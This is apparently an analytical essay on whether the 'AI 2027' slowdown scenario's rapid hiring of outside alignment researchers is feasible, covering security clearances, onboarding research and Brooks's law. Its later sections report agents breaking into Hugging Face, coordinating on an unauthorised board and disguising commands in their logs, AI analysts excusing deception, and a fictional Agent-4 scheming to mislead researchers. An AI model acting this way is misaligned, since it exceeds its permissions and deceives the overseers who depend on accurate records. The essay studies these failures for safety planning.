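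Under the eCFR, the responsible agency may grant contractors temporary access up to Top Secret, but only if it has no adverse information that calls their eligibility into question. This access lasts up to a year unless the agency extends it, which is longer than needed for the whole slowdown ending. A temporary Top Secret clearance doesn't by itself give access to nuclear weapons data, NATO information or the government's secure communications systems, though few alignment researchers would need any of those. The authority that controls a special compartment decides whether temporary access is enough for that compartment.

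The necessary checks are fairly light. An older federal regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, sets a minimum for people the government has never investigated. Officials must review the completed questionnaire, immediately request an expedited full investigation, and check FBI and defence records. Directive 8 has replaced the standards of that period, so this list is only a guide to what an agency would do today. None of these steps would have to take more than a few days for a small group of urgent cases.

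DCSA doesn't publish how long interim clearances take or how many applicants get them. The closest figure is for "preliminary determinations", which let people start work while their investigation continues. These took an average of 24 days at the Top Secret tier from April to June 2026. About 80 percent of people going through vetting can start before a final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

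If the same share applied to the first intake, 32 of the forty could start early. This estimate is rough because the 80 percent covers all kinds of jobs, including many with no access to secrets, and relies on incomplete reports from agencies. Alignment researchers may do worse than average. Henderson lists foreign involvement among the things that can greatly prolong a case, and people in such an international field are likely to have close foreign friends and colleagues.

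With a 24-day wait, the newcomers would miss October, when they are supposed to help expose Agent-4 and build Safer-1, but they would arrive in time for almost all the work on Safer-2. A delay of three or four weeks is serious at OpenBrain's pace, but far less damaging than one of eight months.

Temporary access also gives officials a great deal of power over the people who hold it. If derogatory information turns up later, the agency can withdraw access at once, and the researcher can't appeal. OpenBrain hires outsiders partly because they will disagree with its staff, but the project fired people in May for sympathising with AI safety. A newcomer who wanted to argue for a longer pause might reasonably fear that an official would look for a reason to remove them. The government could reduce that fear by promising an independent review of any withdrawal within a few days, although the rules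 don't require one.

With one-time access, an outside expert could examine a particular piece of evidence, such as the contradictory answers from the frozen copies of Agent-4, and give the Oversight Committee an opinion. Such access would be poorly suited to months of research.

### People who already hold a clearance

People with a current clearance are much faster to bring in. Under the eCFR, a current clearance of the right scope counts for a new job without further investigation or adjudication, unless significant new derogatory information has emerged. Moving a vetted person within the Defense Department takes up to two days on average. The council has no comparable figure for moves between departments.

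Even people who already hold a clearance can face delays. The government now checks them continuously through automated record searches. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors told DCSA an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract or special access programme, and that they have no reliable timetable for resolving one. The intelligence agencies also warn applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the agencies' own process.

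OpenBrain would find only some of the people it wants among those who already have clearances. Security specialists, red-teamers and researchers who have worked at defence contractors or national laboratories are more likely to have clearances than academics or staff at small non-profits. If it recruited mainly by clearance, it would get people who could start immediately but might know little about superhuman AI.

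This route could matter most for the second intake. *AI 2027* says some of the May security measures also apply at the companies trailing OpenBrain. If clearances are among them, many of the rivals' alignment researchers would have been cleared for months by the November merger. OpenBrain could then take in a hundred or more people without starting any new investigations, which makes "hundreds" by January far more believable.

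Under the rules, outsiders who don't want to become employees can work as consultants. Consultants go through the same clearance process as employees and, except on authorised visits, may see classified information only on the company's premises. A researcher could therefore keep a post at a university or non-profit while working in OpenBrain's building. This is close to the kind of residency that critics of the companies would be more likely to accept, though the researcher's own employer would still learn nothing classified.

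### People who aren't US citizens

Citizenship is the hardest barrier. The eCFR requires contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may need access to classified information, and it bars non-citizens from temporary eligibility. Under these rules, they can get access only through a limited access authorisation.

A limited access authorisation requires all of the following:

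- The person has unique or unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs.
- No American who already has a clearance, or could get one, is readily available.
- A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract approves it.

Some alignment researchers could meet these conditions. But the authorisation doesn't cover Top Secret or intelligence information, or anything the US hasn't approved for release to the researcher's own country. If the silo is Top Secret, a British or Canadian interpretability researcher couldn't enter it with this authorisation, however skilled they were.

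Naturalised Americans meet the citizenship requirement and can prove their citizenship with a naturalisation certificate. The foreign-born share of AI researchers would therefore overstate the share that the requirement excludes. Relatives abroad could still slow a naturalised citizen's clearance investigation.

The exclusion could shrink the first intake considerably. If a hundred qualified people were willing to come and 40 percent of them were foreign citizens, OpenBrain would have sixty candidates left and could still find forty. On the narrower count, with eighty qualified people and half of them willing, the same share would leave only twenty-four. The 40 percent is illustrative, but the field clearly includes many foreigners, since its largest organisation in the September 2025 count is the UK AI Security Institute.

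Many of the institute's staff may have been through British vetting, but that wouldn't give them an American clearance under the contractor rules. The two governments would have to agree to share the material, which is more a political decision than a security one. Such an agreement can be reached quickly when leaders want it.

The government can avoid much of the problem by choosing carefully what to classify. It could classify Agent-4's weights and training methods as Top Secret, and keep some of the alignment work at a lower level or unclassified. Foreign researchers could then study transcripts, design tests and criticise safety cases. They would know less about the system than their American colleagues, and might not be allowed to see some of the information they needed.

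### What "vetting" could mean

The wording of *AI 2027* allows for a first intake that never gets clearances. Officials could amend the May contract to give forty named people access to unclassified company secrets. OpenBrain would then vet them itself in a few days.

A company can check references, publications, court records and financial interests, and it can talk to former colleagues. Unlike the government, it has no general right to search FBI files or the records of past security investigations. In such a small field, OpenBrain's ten silo researchers would probably know many of the forty already. Knowing them would help in judging competence but not much in finding a spy, and it could lead the ten to pick friends who think as they do.

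Espionage is a central danger in the scenario. Even after the security clearances in May, one spy, who isn't a Chinese national, remains at OpenBrain and passes its algorithmic secrets to Beijing. Many of those secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, so a newcomer could do harm without copying any files.

Forty newcomers would increase a silo of 250 people by 16 percent, and another 300 would bring it to more than twice its original size. The danger from spies would probably grow faster than the headcount, because people admitted in a hurry are more likely to be spies than those already inside. After the leak to the *New York Times*, a foreign intelligence service would expect OpenBrain to look for outside help. It could identify likely recruits from published papers, then approach them or break into their phones before OpenBrain called them.

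But full clearance failed to catch the existing spy, and waiting for it would leave OpenBrain without outside help for most of the slowdown. The company thinks its best model may be plotting against it, and finding out seems worth a somewhat higher risk of leaks, especially if OpenBrain limits what each newcomer can see.

Researchers could do the October work with limited access. They could question frozen copies of Agent-4 from a terminal in a guarded room, with transcripts of earlier sessions, without copying the model's weights or reading the code that trained it. OpenBrain could start people on this after a few days of company vetting, then give them the details of Safer-1's training when their temporary clearances came through in November. If the government had classified the transcripts, researchers would need at least temporary eligibility even to start.

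### Clearing researchers before the crisis

The surest way to avoid the wait is to start early. At the mid-2026 industry average, someone who wanted a Top Secret clearance by 15 October 2027 would have to start the process by 14 February. Investigating 200 alignment researchers would add little to the government's workload. DCSA handled about 142,000 initial investigations at the Top Secret tier in the year to March 2026, so 200 more would be an increase of about 0.14 percent.

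The rules make it harder than it should be to clear outside researchers in advance. A company may request clearances only for the minimum number of people it needs, and the regulation, which Jones quotes, forbids building up a "cache of cleared employees". OpenBrain could sponsor a hundred outsiders only if they had real classified work to do, not simply because it might want their help one day.

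A defence contract could provide that work by requiring the company to have outside researchers review the safety of its models every few months, and by naming the positions that need access. The reviewers would have a legitimate reason to hold clearances, and they would learn something about the company's systems before an emergency. The contract would also have to protect reviewers whose findings were unwelcome, or the company could end their access shortly before an emergency in which it needed them.

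Government agencies could sponsor researchers directly. Consultants who work directly for an agency fall outside the contractor programme, and the agency decides on their eligibility under its own procedures. A national AI institute could use this route to keep a reserve of university and non-profit researchers, with regular classified exercises to justify their access. The researchers would also have a sponsor independent of OpenBrain.

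The Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance policy across the government, has told agencies to let contractor staff in key management and oversight roles apply for clearances even when no single contract would justify it. The policy doesn't obviously extend to outside scientists, but it shows that the government can clear people without tying the clearance to a particular contract.

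Cleared researchers also need a secure place to work. Participants at the March NISPPAC meeting heard about an arrangement that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own secure facilities. Non-profits could use something similar for reviews and exercises. Their staff would then have clearances, and some practice working under the rules that come with them, before a crisis.

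## How long does a newcomer take to become useful?

An experienced outsider with good access could probably answer a narrow question about OpenBrain's models within a week or two, but would probably need several months of learning before designing a new way to train them. The slowdown ending relies on both kinds of work. The first intake helps to expose Agent-4 in October 2027, and by January 2028 hundreds of people who joined within the past month have helped to develop Safer-2. If these recruits arrived evenly over that month, they had been there for two weeks on average.

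### What a newcomer has to learn

Outside experts already know how to design an experiment, spot a flaw in an argument and tell a real effect from noise, but the rest of what they need to know is specific to the lab. They have to learn its code and tools, such as how to start a training run and where to find past results. They also have to learn about the particular model, including how the lab trained it and which tests it may have learned to recognize as tests. Finally, they need to learn who knows what, so that they can find the colleague who has already tried an idea or can explain a strange result.

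Some of this would be easier at OpenBrain than at a company today. In AI 2027 the AIs do all the coding, so a newcomer could describe an experiment in plain English without knowing the code. The silo is also small enough for a newcomer to meet every close colleague in a day.

The model would be the hardest thing for a newcomer to learn, but OpenBrain's staff haven't worked with it for long either. Agent-4 is weeks old when the committee votes, and Safer-1 is new to everyone in October. The insiders' advantage is that they know the earlier models and remember which training methods failed.

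### Ramp-up in large software projects

Nobody has published a study of ramp-up times for alignment researchers at AI companies. The best measurements come from software development. *Developer Fluency* (Zhou and Mockus, 2010) tracked how many tasks developers completed each month after joining a project. The number levelled off within a few months on small and medium projects and within 12 months on large ones. Productivity adjusted for task difficulty was still rising at the end of the three years measured. Over the same period, developers gradually moved on to tasks that mattered more to the whole project.

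Software teams plan for a similar delay. In interviews for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019), eleven people from eight organisations suggested that a new team member needs support for around three months.

*Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, compared new developers with existing ones in eight product groups at Microsoft, including one where 49 percent of the developers were new. Newcomers first caught up on the number of changes they submitted, then on the number of lines they changed, and last on the number of files they changed, which takes a broader understanding of the system. Catching up on files took roughly twice as long as on submitted changes. Microsoft kept the actual times confidential, so the study gives only relative ones.

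Middle-level and senior hires typically took about 20 percent longer than entry-level hires to submit their first change, and 22 percent longer to catch up on files. They may have had harder assignments, so they didn't necessarily learn more slowly. Still, OpenBrain would have little reason to expect a famous researcher to learn its systems faster than a recent graduate. It also couldn't infer much from a quick start, because an early first change barely predicted how soon someone would reach full productivity.

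Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed 411 developers who had joined Microsoft within roughly the past year. About two thirds said that poor documentation had delayed their first change, and many had lost time getting access and permissions. Having a mentor and asking a lot of questions generally helped. A silo would probably do badly on documentation and access, since its purpose is to restrict information and its staff have been working too fast to write much down. But the new hires said that the most helpful colleagues were those who had recently got up to speed themselves. By December the first intake would be in that position and could guide the second.

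Learning who knows what takes longer still in a big company. *Large Scale Analysis of New Employee Network Dynamics* (Wan, 2023) examined more than 10,000 people who joined Microsoft in the first three months of 2022. After six months, their networks of contacts still lagged well behind those of established employees. Many of the new hires worked remotely, and Microsoft is vastly larger than the silo, so this figure is much too pessimistic for the first intake. It is more relevant to the second, which more than doubles the silo just after OpenBrain absorbs much of the staff of five rivals.

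Software studies probably overstate the delay for researchers in general. A developer's change has to fit into a product that thousands of people are building, whereas a researcher can often run a standalone experiment. Changing how a frontier model is trained is more like the developer's work, because one change can affect everything the model does.

### Do star performers stay good when they move?

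OpenBrain wants "top" researchers, who built their track records elsewhere. In *Can They Take it With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda followed star analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Those who changed employers performed worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years.

The published version, *Can They Take It With Them?*, reports that stars who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years. The decline was largest among those who moved to weaker firms or moved alone. Stars who moved to better firms or took colleagues with them had no significant decline.

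Most outside alignment researchers would be making the favourable kind of move, because OpenBrain has far more computing power and better models than a university or non-profit. The findings also suggest that OpenBrain should recruit whole teams. Five people from one interpretability group already know each other's strengths and share a way of working, so they would have less to learn than five strangers. The November merger could bring in whole alignment teams from rivals, if OpenBrain kept them together when they arrived.

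These studies may make team moves look better than they are, because banks probably hire whole teams when they already expect them to do well. The studies also report changes over years, so an analyst could have had a very slow first month that doesn't show in the results, and the first month matters most for OpenBrain.

Heart surgeons offer a cleaner comparison because some operate at several hospitals, so the same surgeon's results can be compared between them. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano found that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not significantly with operations done elsewhere. Their abstract, reproduced by Healthcare Economist (2009), reports preliminary evidence that the cause is familiarity with the hospital's own assets.

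*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* reports on 71 heart surgeons who performed more than 6,500 operations in the ten years after a breakthrough procedure was introduced. Practice at the same procedure improved their results more than practice at related ones, but the gains were also more specific to the hospital where they practised. If research works the same way, an expert's most specialised skills will lose the most value in a move. Someone who has spent three years perfecting probes for one family of models may find that they work poorly on Agent-4, though a general sense of how probes can give misleading results would still be useful.

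Surgery depends more on familiarity with the workplace than research does, because a surgeon has to coordinate with a team in real time. Researchers can pause to look something up, and can check a colleague's written argument even if they are new to the lab. The analysts are a closer match to researchers, since their work is mostly reading, judging and writing.

### How long alignment programmes take

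The length of training programmes shows how much time people in the field allow for learning. Most of the entries below come from cleverhack's November 2026 list.

| Programme | Length | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | Engineers who need the technical skills for alignment work |
| MATS | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months more | People doing research with an experienced mentor |
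| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Small teams taking a project from idea to publication |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Technical people from any background |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | People moving into full-time AI safety work |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | Established technical leaders |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Experienced researchers with their own long-term agenda |

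Most carefully chosen people can finish a piece of research in three or four months. Over 80 percent of the fellows in one earlier cohort of the Anthropic programme produced papers, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for students. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for the cohort starting in January 2027, says applicants don't need previous experience of machine learning. But the programme accepts only about 1.6 percent of applicants, so its fellows are unusually able. They also work closely with mentors, who are scarce in the field.

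The programmes are also good at bringing people into the field long term. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's first cohort went on to work there full time, according to Gravityer's *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research*, a copy of the job advertisement. Most earlier MATS participants also stayed in AI safety, and about a tenth founded an organisation in the field. High placement rates show that employers valued these people by the end of the programmes, but not how quickly they became useful.

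This evidence has a large gap. Anthropic tells applicants that they will mainly use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and publicly available services, so fellows can write a paper in four months without learning the company's code or studying an unreleased model. OpenBrain's recruits would have to do both. Four months is how long a research project takes with familiar tools, and a project inside the silo would need extra time for everything specific to OpenBrain.

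The Anthropic Residency would be a better guide, but applications closed only on 22 November 2026, so it has no results yet. Even an established technical leader comes for at least six weeks, which hints at how long the company expects newcomers to need. An older residency, described in Anthropic's *Resident*, lasted 6 to 12 months and was for people from other fields moving into machine learning.

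The longest programme in the table covers the problems closest to OpenBrain's. When it launched its residency, MATS (2026) wrote that foundational problems, including how to oversee systems whose work people can no longer review, often require "years of sustained, concentrated effort." Researchers spend much of that time doing the research rather than learning how to start, and OpenBrain's AIs would greatly shorten the research. They would help less with the thinking people do themselves, such as discovering that a favourite idea doesn't work and understanding why.

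### Retraining OpenBrain's own researchers

OpenBrain could also draw alignment researchers from the about 140 people in the silo who work on making the models more capable, an option *AI 2027* hardly uses. They already know the code, the models and each other, and they have had their clearances since the summer, but they lack knowledge of alignment. The vote to slow down should also leave some of them with less to do.

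No study has measured how long an experienced machine-learning researcher takes to become useful in alignment, but existing training programmes suggest a range. ARENA teaches engineers the technical skills in four or five weeks, and a capabilities researcher already has most of them. The pilot of Anthropic's programme, announced in 2024, gave 10 to 15 people six months, and the company wrote that it had already sped up its safety work by supporting technical people in their "first forays" into the field. Later cohorts have had four months. Someone who already trains frontier models could perhaps finish a first useful alignment project in two or three months, since they wouldn't need to learn the tools. If they started in mid-October, they would be ready between mid-December and mid-January, as work on Safer-2 is ending.

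If a quarter of the 140 switched, OpenBrain would gain 35 alignment researchers, almost as many as the first intake. They could do some useful work immediately, such as finding out why a training run produced an unexpected behaviour, because that relies mostly on what they already know.

OpenBrain would need the outsiders as well as the converts. A person can learn the standard methods of interpretability in a few weeks, but recognising that an elegant solution is worthless takes experience of being wrong. OpenBrain needs more people because Agent-3 cannot recognise such solutions. The converts would also bring the company's existing assumptions. Many spent the past year helping to build Agent-4, and some would find it hard to accept that the methods they had worked on made it deceptive.

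Pairing outside alignment researchers with capabilities researchers would help both, because each group knows things the other doesn't. An outsider who suspected that Agent-4 was hiding something could say what evidence would confirm or rule it out, and a capabilities researcher could say where to find that evidence. Each outsider would then depend less on the original ten-person alignment team.

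### What three outsiders learned in six days

Recent investigations give much more encouraging figures than the ramp-up studies. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, spent six days on its premises over three visits, and published on 26 August.

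OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. The three spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI often supplied it. They also used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, or roughly $22,000 per person for each day on site.

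They learned a great deal. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of them wanted to find out how the test they were taking was scored. Of the agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in, although many recognised that it was outside their task. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents disguised some of their actions by making the record show one command while they ran another.

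A few extra days also changed how much the three understood during the investigation. After the first visit, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. After the second, they worked out that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI put the share at roughly 30 percent. They discovered the disguised actions only on the third visit, when their data covered a little over 90 percent. Until then they had also thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was actually the name of an agent.

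The three could not test the main model involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They could not rule out that agents had tampered with records undetected, and they never found out why so many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions that would matter most to OpenBrain: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and might correct it.

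Some of these limits came from the terms of access, not from a lack of time. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that official investigators of transport accidents get. METR had proposed much wider access before it agreed to these terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenBrain's newcomers would be able to do both, so they could study causes that the three could not.

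The three were also better prepared than most of OpenBrain's recruits would be. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and on 28 July it had published a description of how an investigation like this might work. Six of the seven questions the three agreed on with OpenAI resemble ones in that description, so they didn't have to spend their first visit deciding what to ask.

METR also reported, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), that outside researchers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks.

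### Investigating a model and designing one

These outsiders worked quickly because their tasks had clear limits. An investigator starts with a question and a fixed body of evidence, and can ask insiders to explain whatever is confusing. A wrong guess wastes a few days and damages nothing. Reviewing a company's argument that its models are safe, as METR did for Anthropic's risk report, is similar.

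Designing a training method has none of these advantages. Nobody knows in advance which facts about the model will matter, and much of the relevant knowledge is about failures that nobody wrote down. A researcher can judge a method only after training a model with it. Even then, a bad method can look successful, because a deceptive model may behave well whenever it expects a test.

In October, the first intake mostly investigates, questioning frozen copies of Agent-4 and looking for contradictions in their answers. This requires a sharp understanding of interpretability but very little knowledge of OpenBrain's code. The evidence from OpenAI suggests that a few well-prepared people could produce a first account within days and a much better one within a month. That is fast enough for the scenario if OpenBrain's leaders are willing to act on the first account. But OpenBrain's existing staff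 and AIs would have to train Safer-1 that same month, though the newcomers could argue for faithful chain of thought, which the field already knows well.

AI 2027 credits the second intake with design work, the repeated training and revising that leads to Safer-2. Because Safer-1 reasons in plain English, newcomers could start comparing its reasoning with the intended goals within days. They would have much more trouble deciding what to change. A strange passage in the reasoning might come from the new method, the data, or a quirk that every OpenBrain model has had for years, and someone who had been there for two weeks couldn't easily tell which.

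The first intake would be far better placed by mid-January. People who started in mid-October would have had three months, about as long as software teams expect to support a newcomer. If they had to wait until 8 November for temporary clearances, they would have had just over two. The story is therefore most believable if about fifty people who know the models design Safer-2, and the hundreds of newcomers help them read, test and criticise it.

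A newcomer could still contribute a lot to design by bringing in a complete method from outside. Someone who had spent years on an unusual approach could explain it on the first morning, and the AIs could have a version running by the evening. But hundreds of newcomers would bring many such methods, and choosing which to try on a frontier model requires some idea of how that model will respond. People with more experience of OpenBrain's models would therefore have to make that choice.

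### Can AI assistants shorten the wait?

AI already helps people get started with unfamiliar software. In *AI 2027* it could help much more, because a newcomer in the silo could ask an AI about any code, old experiment or recorded decision. Research on current assistants partly supports this. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review of earlier studies, reports that assistants let developers start using a new framework immediately instead of working through long tutorials. In one study it covers, 69 percent of participants said that a tool for translating code had also taught them something.

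Other results seem less favourable. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) cites controlled experiments in which AI tools from early 2025 did not make experienced open-source developers faster at their everyday work. These experiments are weak evidence about what would happen in 2027, because today's models are far stronger and newcomers have more to gain from explanations than experienced developers do.

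*LACY* (2026), a paper on helping developers learn unfamiliar code, offers a more relevant comparison. It cites research in which experienced contributors to a project produced expert-level insights 70 percent of the time when using AI tools, compared with 48 percent for less experienced contributors. The paper concludes that AI helps people who already understand the code more than those who need to learn it. The two figures alone don't show this, since experienced contributors would presumably do better than less experienced ones even without AI. *LACY* more convincingly points out that most AI helpers for newcomers only answer questions. Newcomers often don't know what to ask, so OpenBrain could have its AIs prepare a guided course for each recruit before the first day.

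The Hugging Face investigation is the best recent test of what AI can do for outsiders. Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, and Wijk and colleagues say it would have been "completely infeasible" to do similar work in the time without AI. But their AI analysts also made serious mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, and the three human investigators had no time to check most of it.

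The analysts were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one made a plainly deceptive act sound innocent. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have caught one.

Newcomers at OpenBrain would face a worse version of this difficulty. Agent-4 could explain its own training faster and more fully than anyone else, but it has a strong incentive to mislead them. Agent-3 would be safer to ask but could explain less about Agent-4. Either could show a newcomer how to run an experiment or find a file, which might cut weeks of learning to days. To judge how far to trust Agent-4, newcomers would have to read its transcripts and check its answers against evidence it couldn't have altered.

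## Does research speed up when a team grows fivefold in weeks?

A team that grows from ten alignment researchers to fifty would probably work about twice as fast once the newcomers have learned the work. In the first weeks it could even be slower than the original ten, who would spend much of their time teaching. *AI 2027* says the first intake quintuples OpenBrain's expertise, but that doesn't make progress five times as fast, and software engineers have argued for fifty years about how large the shortfall is.

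### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of Operating System/360, the software for a family of IBM computers, in the mid-1960s. The system came out late and cost several times the estimate, as Brooks admitted in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), his book of essays on large programming projects. Its second chapter proposes Brooks's law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

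He gave three reasons. Newcomers have to be taught by the people already doing the work. Communication also grows faster than the team, because a team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. And some work has to happen in a fixed order, so extra people can't shorten it.

In Brooks's example, three people plan to finish a job of 12 person-months in four months, but the work planned for the first month takes two months. If they underestimated only that part, nine person-months of work remain, and the three would finish at the end of month five. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them while the other two keep working, which leaves seven person-months of work for a team of five.

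On those figures, the larger team would finish after 4.4 months, sooner than the original three people would. Brooks still concluded that the project would be just as late as if nobody had been added, because the manager has to divide the job again, which wastes some finished work, and allow more time for testing. This extra work would have to reach three person-months to cancel the gain, and Brooks didn't estimate it. His example therefore depends more on how badly new people disrupt work already under way than on the time spent teaching them.

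### Teaching and talking at OpenBrain

A team of ten has 45 possible pairs of people, and a team of fifty has 1,225. If the second intake brings 300 more, the team of 350 would have 61,075. If each pair needed to talk for five minutes a week, each person would spend 45 minutes a week on these conversations in a team of ten, about four hours in a team of fifty, and about 29 hours in a team of 350.

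OpenBrain could avoid most of this by dividing people into groups. If fifty people worked in ten groups of five, and only the group leaders coordinated with each other, 145 pairs would need to talk instead of 1,225. If 350 people worked in 35 groups of ten, 2,170 pairs would need to talk. The full formula applies only when everyone's work depends on everyone else's.

Teaching the newcomers is a more immediate problem. If each of the forty takes up a tenth of an insider's week, OpenBrain loses the equivalent of four of its ten insiders. At a quarter of a week each, teaching takes up all ten insiders' time. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has published measurements of teaching time for alignment researchers.

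A newcomer who takes up a tenth of an insider's week increases the team's total output by doing more than a tenth of an insider's weekly work. An experienced researcher questioning frozen copies of Agent-4 might manage that within days. But a newcomer's work can't simply replace an insider's. If all ten insiders were busy teaching, nobody on the alignment team who remembers why earlier training methods failed would be free to work on Safer-1.

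If each newcomer took up a tenth of a teacher's week, the 300 people in the second intake would need 30 full-time teachers from a team of 50. If each took up a quarter, they would need 75, more than the whole team. OpenBrain would then have to admit people in batches or borrow teachers from the 140 people in the silo who work on making the models more capable.

V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimated that large projects could sustain growth of 30 percent a year, and that faster growth would strain the informal ways people share information. Brooks cited the estimate in the book's endnotes (O'Reilly's *Notes and References*). The alignment team grows by 400 percent in October alone. The silo as a whole is a fairer comparison, because Vyssotsky was describing large projects, but it would also more than double within three months. However, his estimate is one engineer's judgement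 from half a century ago, before AI assistants could explain things to newcomers.

Work that people can't divide also limits the speedup. Suppose half of October goes on a training run for Safer-1, which extra people can't shorten, and the other half on work that people can divide perfectly. A team five times as large would cut the second half from two weeks to two working days, so the month's work would take 2.4 weeks instead of four. That is 1.7 times as fast, and even a larger team could not be more than twice as fast.

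### How well the law has held up

In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, McConnell (1999) wrote that he had often preached the law but no longer believed it. He argued that late projects are usually much later than their managers think, so a manager who expects to finish in three weeks adds nobody and six months later wishes they had. When a project adds people and still misses its new deadline, the team blames the newcomers, although the deadline may never have been realistic. McConnell also thought Brooks exaggerated the time needed to teach newcomers, because he doubted that three people could do so much in two months that explaining it would take a whole month.

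McConnell relied mostly on experience and argument, but his point about teaching fits the first intake well, because Agent-4 and Safer-1 are new to the insiders too. The second intake is harder to defend, because McConnell accepted that every project reaches a point after which new people do harm, and hundreds of people join OpenBrain in the last month of work on Safer-2. But he also cited advice from a NASA software laboratory that supports the scenario, which was to begin with a small senior staff and add more people once the main design is mostly complete. OpenBrain makes its main design decision, to use faithful chain of thought, before the hundreds arrive.

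Meyer's *A theorem of software engineering* summarises several studies of project schedules that McConnell had surveyed in a book. In all of them, adding people could shorten a project by no more than 25 percent of its "nominal" schedule, which is the best schedule according to standard estimates. A job with a nominal schedule of four months would therefore take at least three, however many people joined.

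The 25 percent limit applies to projects that start with about the right number of people. Ten is probably far too few for OpenBrain's emergency, so many of the forty newcomers would bring the team up to a sensible size, and the limit would matter only for people beyond that.

*An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* uses the project database of QSM, a company that sells software-estimation services. Projects with large teams didn't take notably longer than average. Large teams helped somewhat on small projects, but the advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. They also produced more defects than average and cost between three and almost eight times as much. The comparison doesn't separate teams that started large from those that grew late, and managers may have added the most people to projects already in trouble. OpenBrain could easily afford the extra cost, but the defects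 are a bigger concern because an unnoticed flaw in Safer-2's training could leave it misaligned.

Tarek Abdel-Hamid tested Brooks's law with computer simulations in the late 1980s. His system-dynamics models included the effects of new staff gaining experience, taking up their colleagues' time and adding to communication. In the simulations, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but didn't always make it later. The results depend on the rates he assumed for learning and teaching, which are also the biggest unknowns at OpenBrain.

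### Conflicting evidence from open-source projects

Open-source software offers much more data because anyone can see who changed which files and when. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that doubling the number of active developers typically multiplied a project's output by about 2.5. They suggested that contributions prompt others to contribute, and that a larger group is more likely to include someone extraordinarily productive.

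Ingo Scholtes and his colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In the 58 projects they studied, with more than 580,000 recorded changes in total, output per person fell as teams grew. Maillart and Sornette replied in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), pointing out that Scholtes had chosen only projects with more than 50 developers, while most projects in their own sample were smaller.

Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, checked this explanation by applying each team's method to both sets of projects. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects. Larger teams were less productive per person in 130 of the 159 projects they could test from Sornette's sample when they used Scholtes's method, but larger teams were more productive per person in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects when they used Sornette's. They found a bias in each method. Sornette's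 team seems to have discarded periods in which team size had little measurable effect, which inflated the average. Scholtes's results were sensitive to the first months of each project, when a few people may upload a lot of code they wrote earlier. Correcting both biases removed about half of the disagreement.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues, 2022) covers 201 software projects, chosen to span the full range of team sizes, with more than 100,000 developers in all. With patterns of collaboration held constant, output per person was 22 to 30 percent lower in teams twice as large, so doubling a team would still raise total output by 40 to 56 percent. Developers also produced much less when they spent more of their time changing other people's code, which suggests that large teams do better when members can work separately.

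The software used to extract the data can also affect the answer. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) used four tools to repeat three influential studies of software projects. Two of the conclusions held with every tool, but one changed.

Gote's figures are the best of these because the sample was designed for this question and the result held for several measures of productivity. They are still only a rough guide to OpenBrain. Open-source teams consist largely of people who come and go freely, and the studies measure coding, which AIs do in *AI 2027*. The projects also grew over years, so the figures are weak evidence about the disruption of quintupling a team in a month.

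### Diminishing returns to parallel research

A factory that doubles all its machines and workers can make at least twice as many goods. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research is different, because a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up research only as far as they can divide the work, avoid repeating each other, and combine their results.

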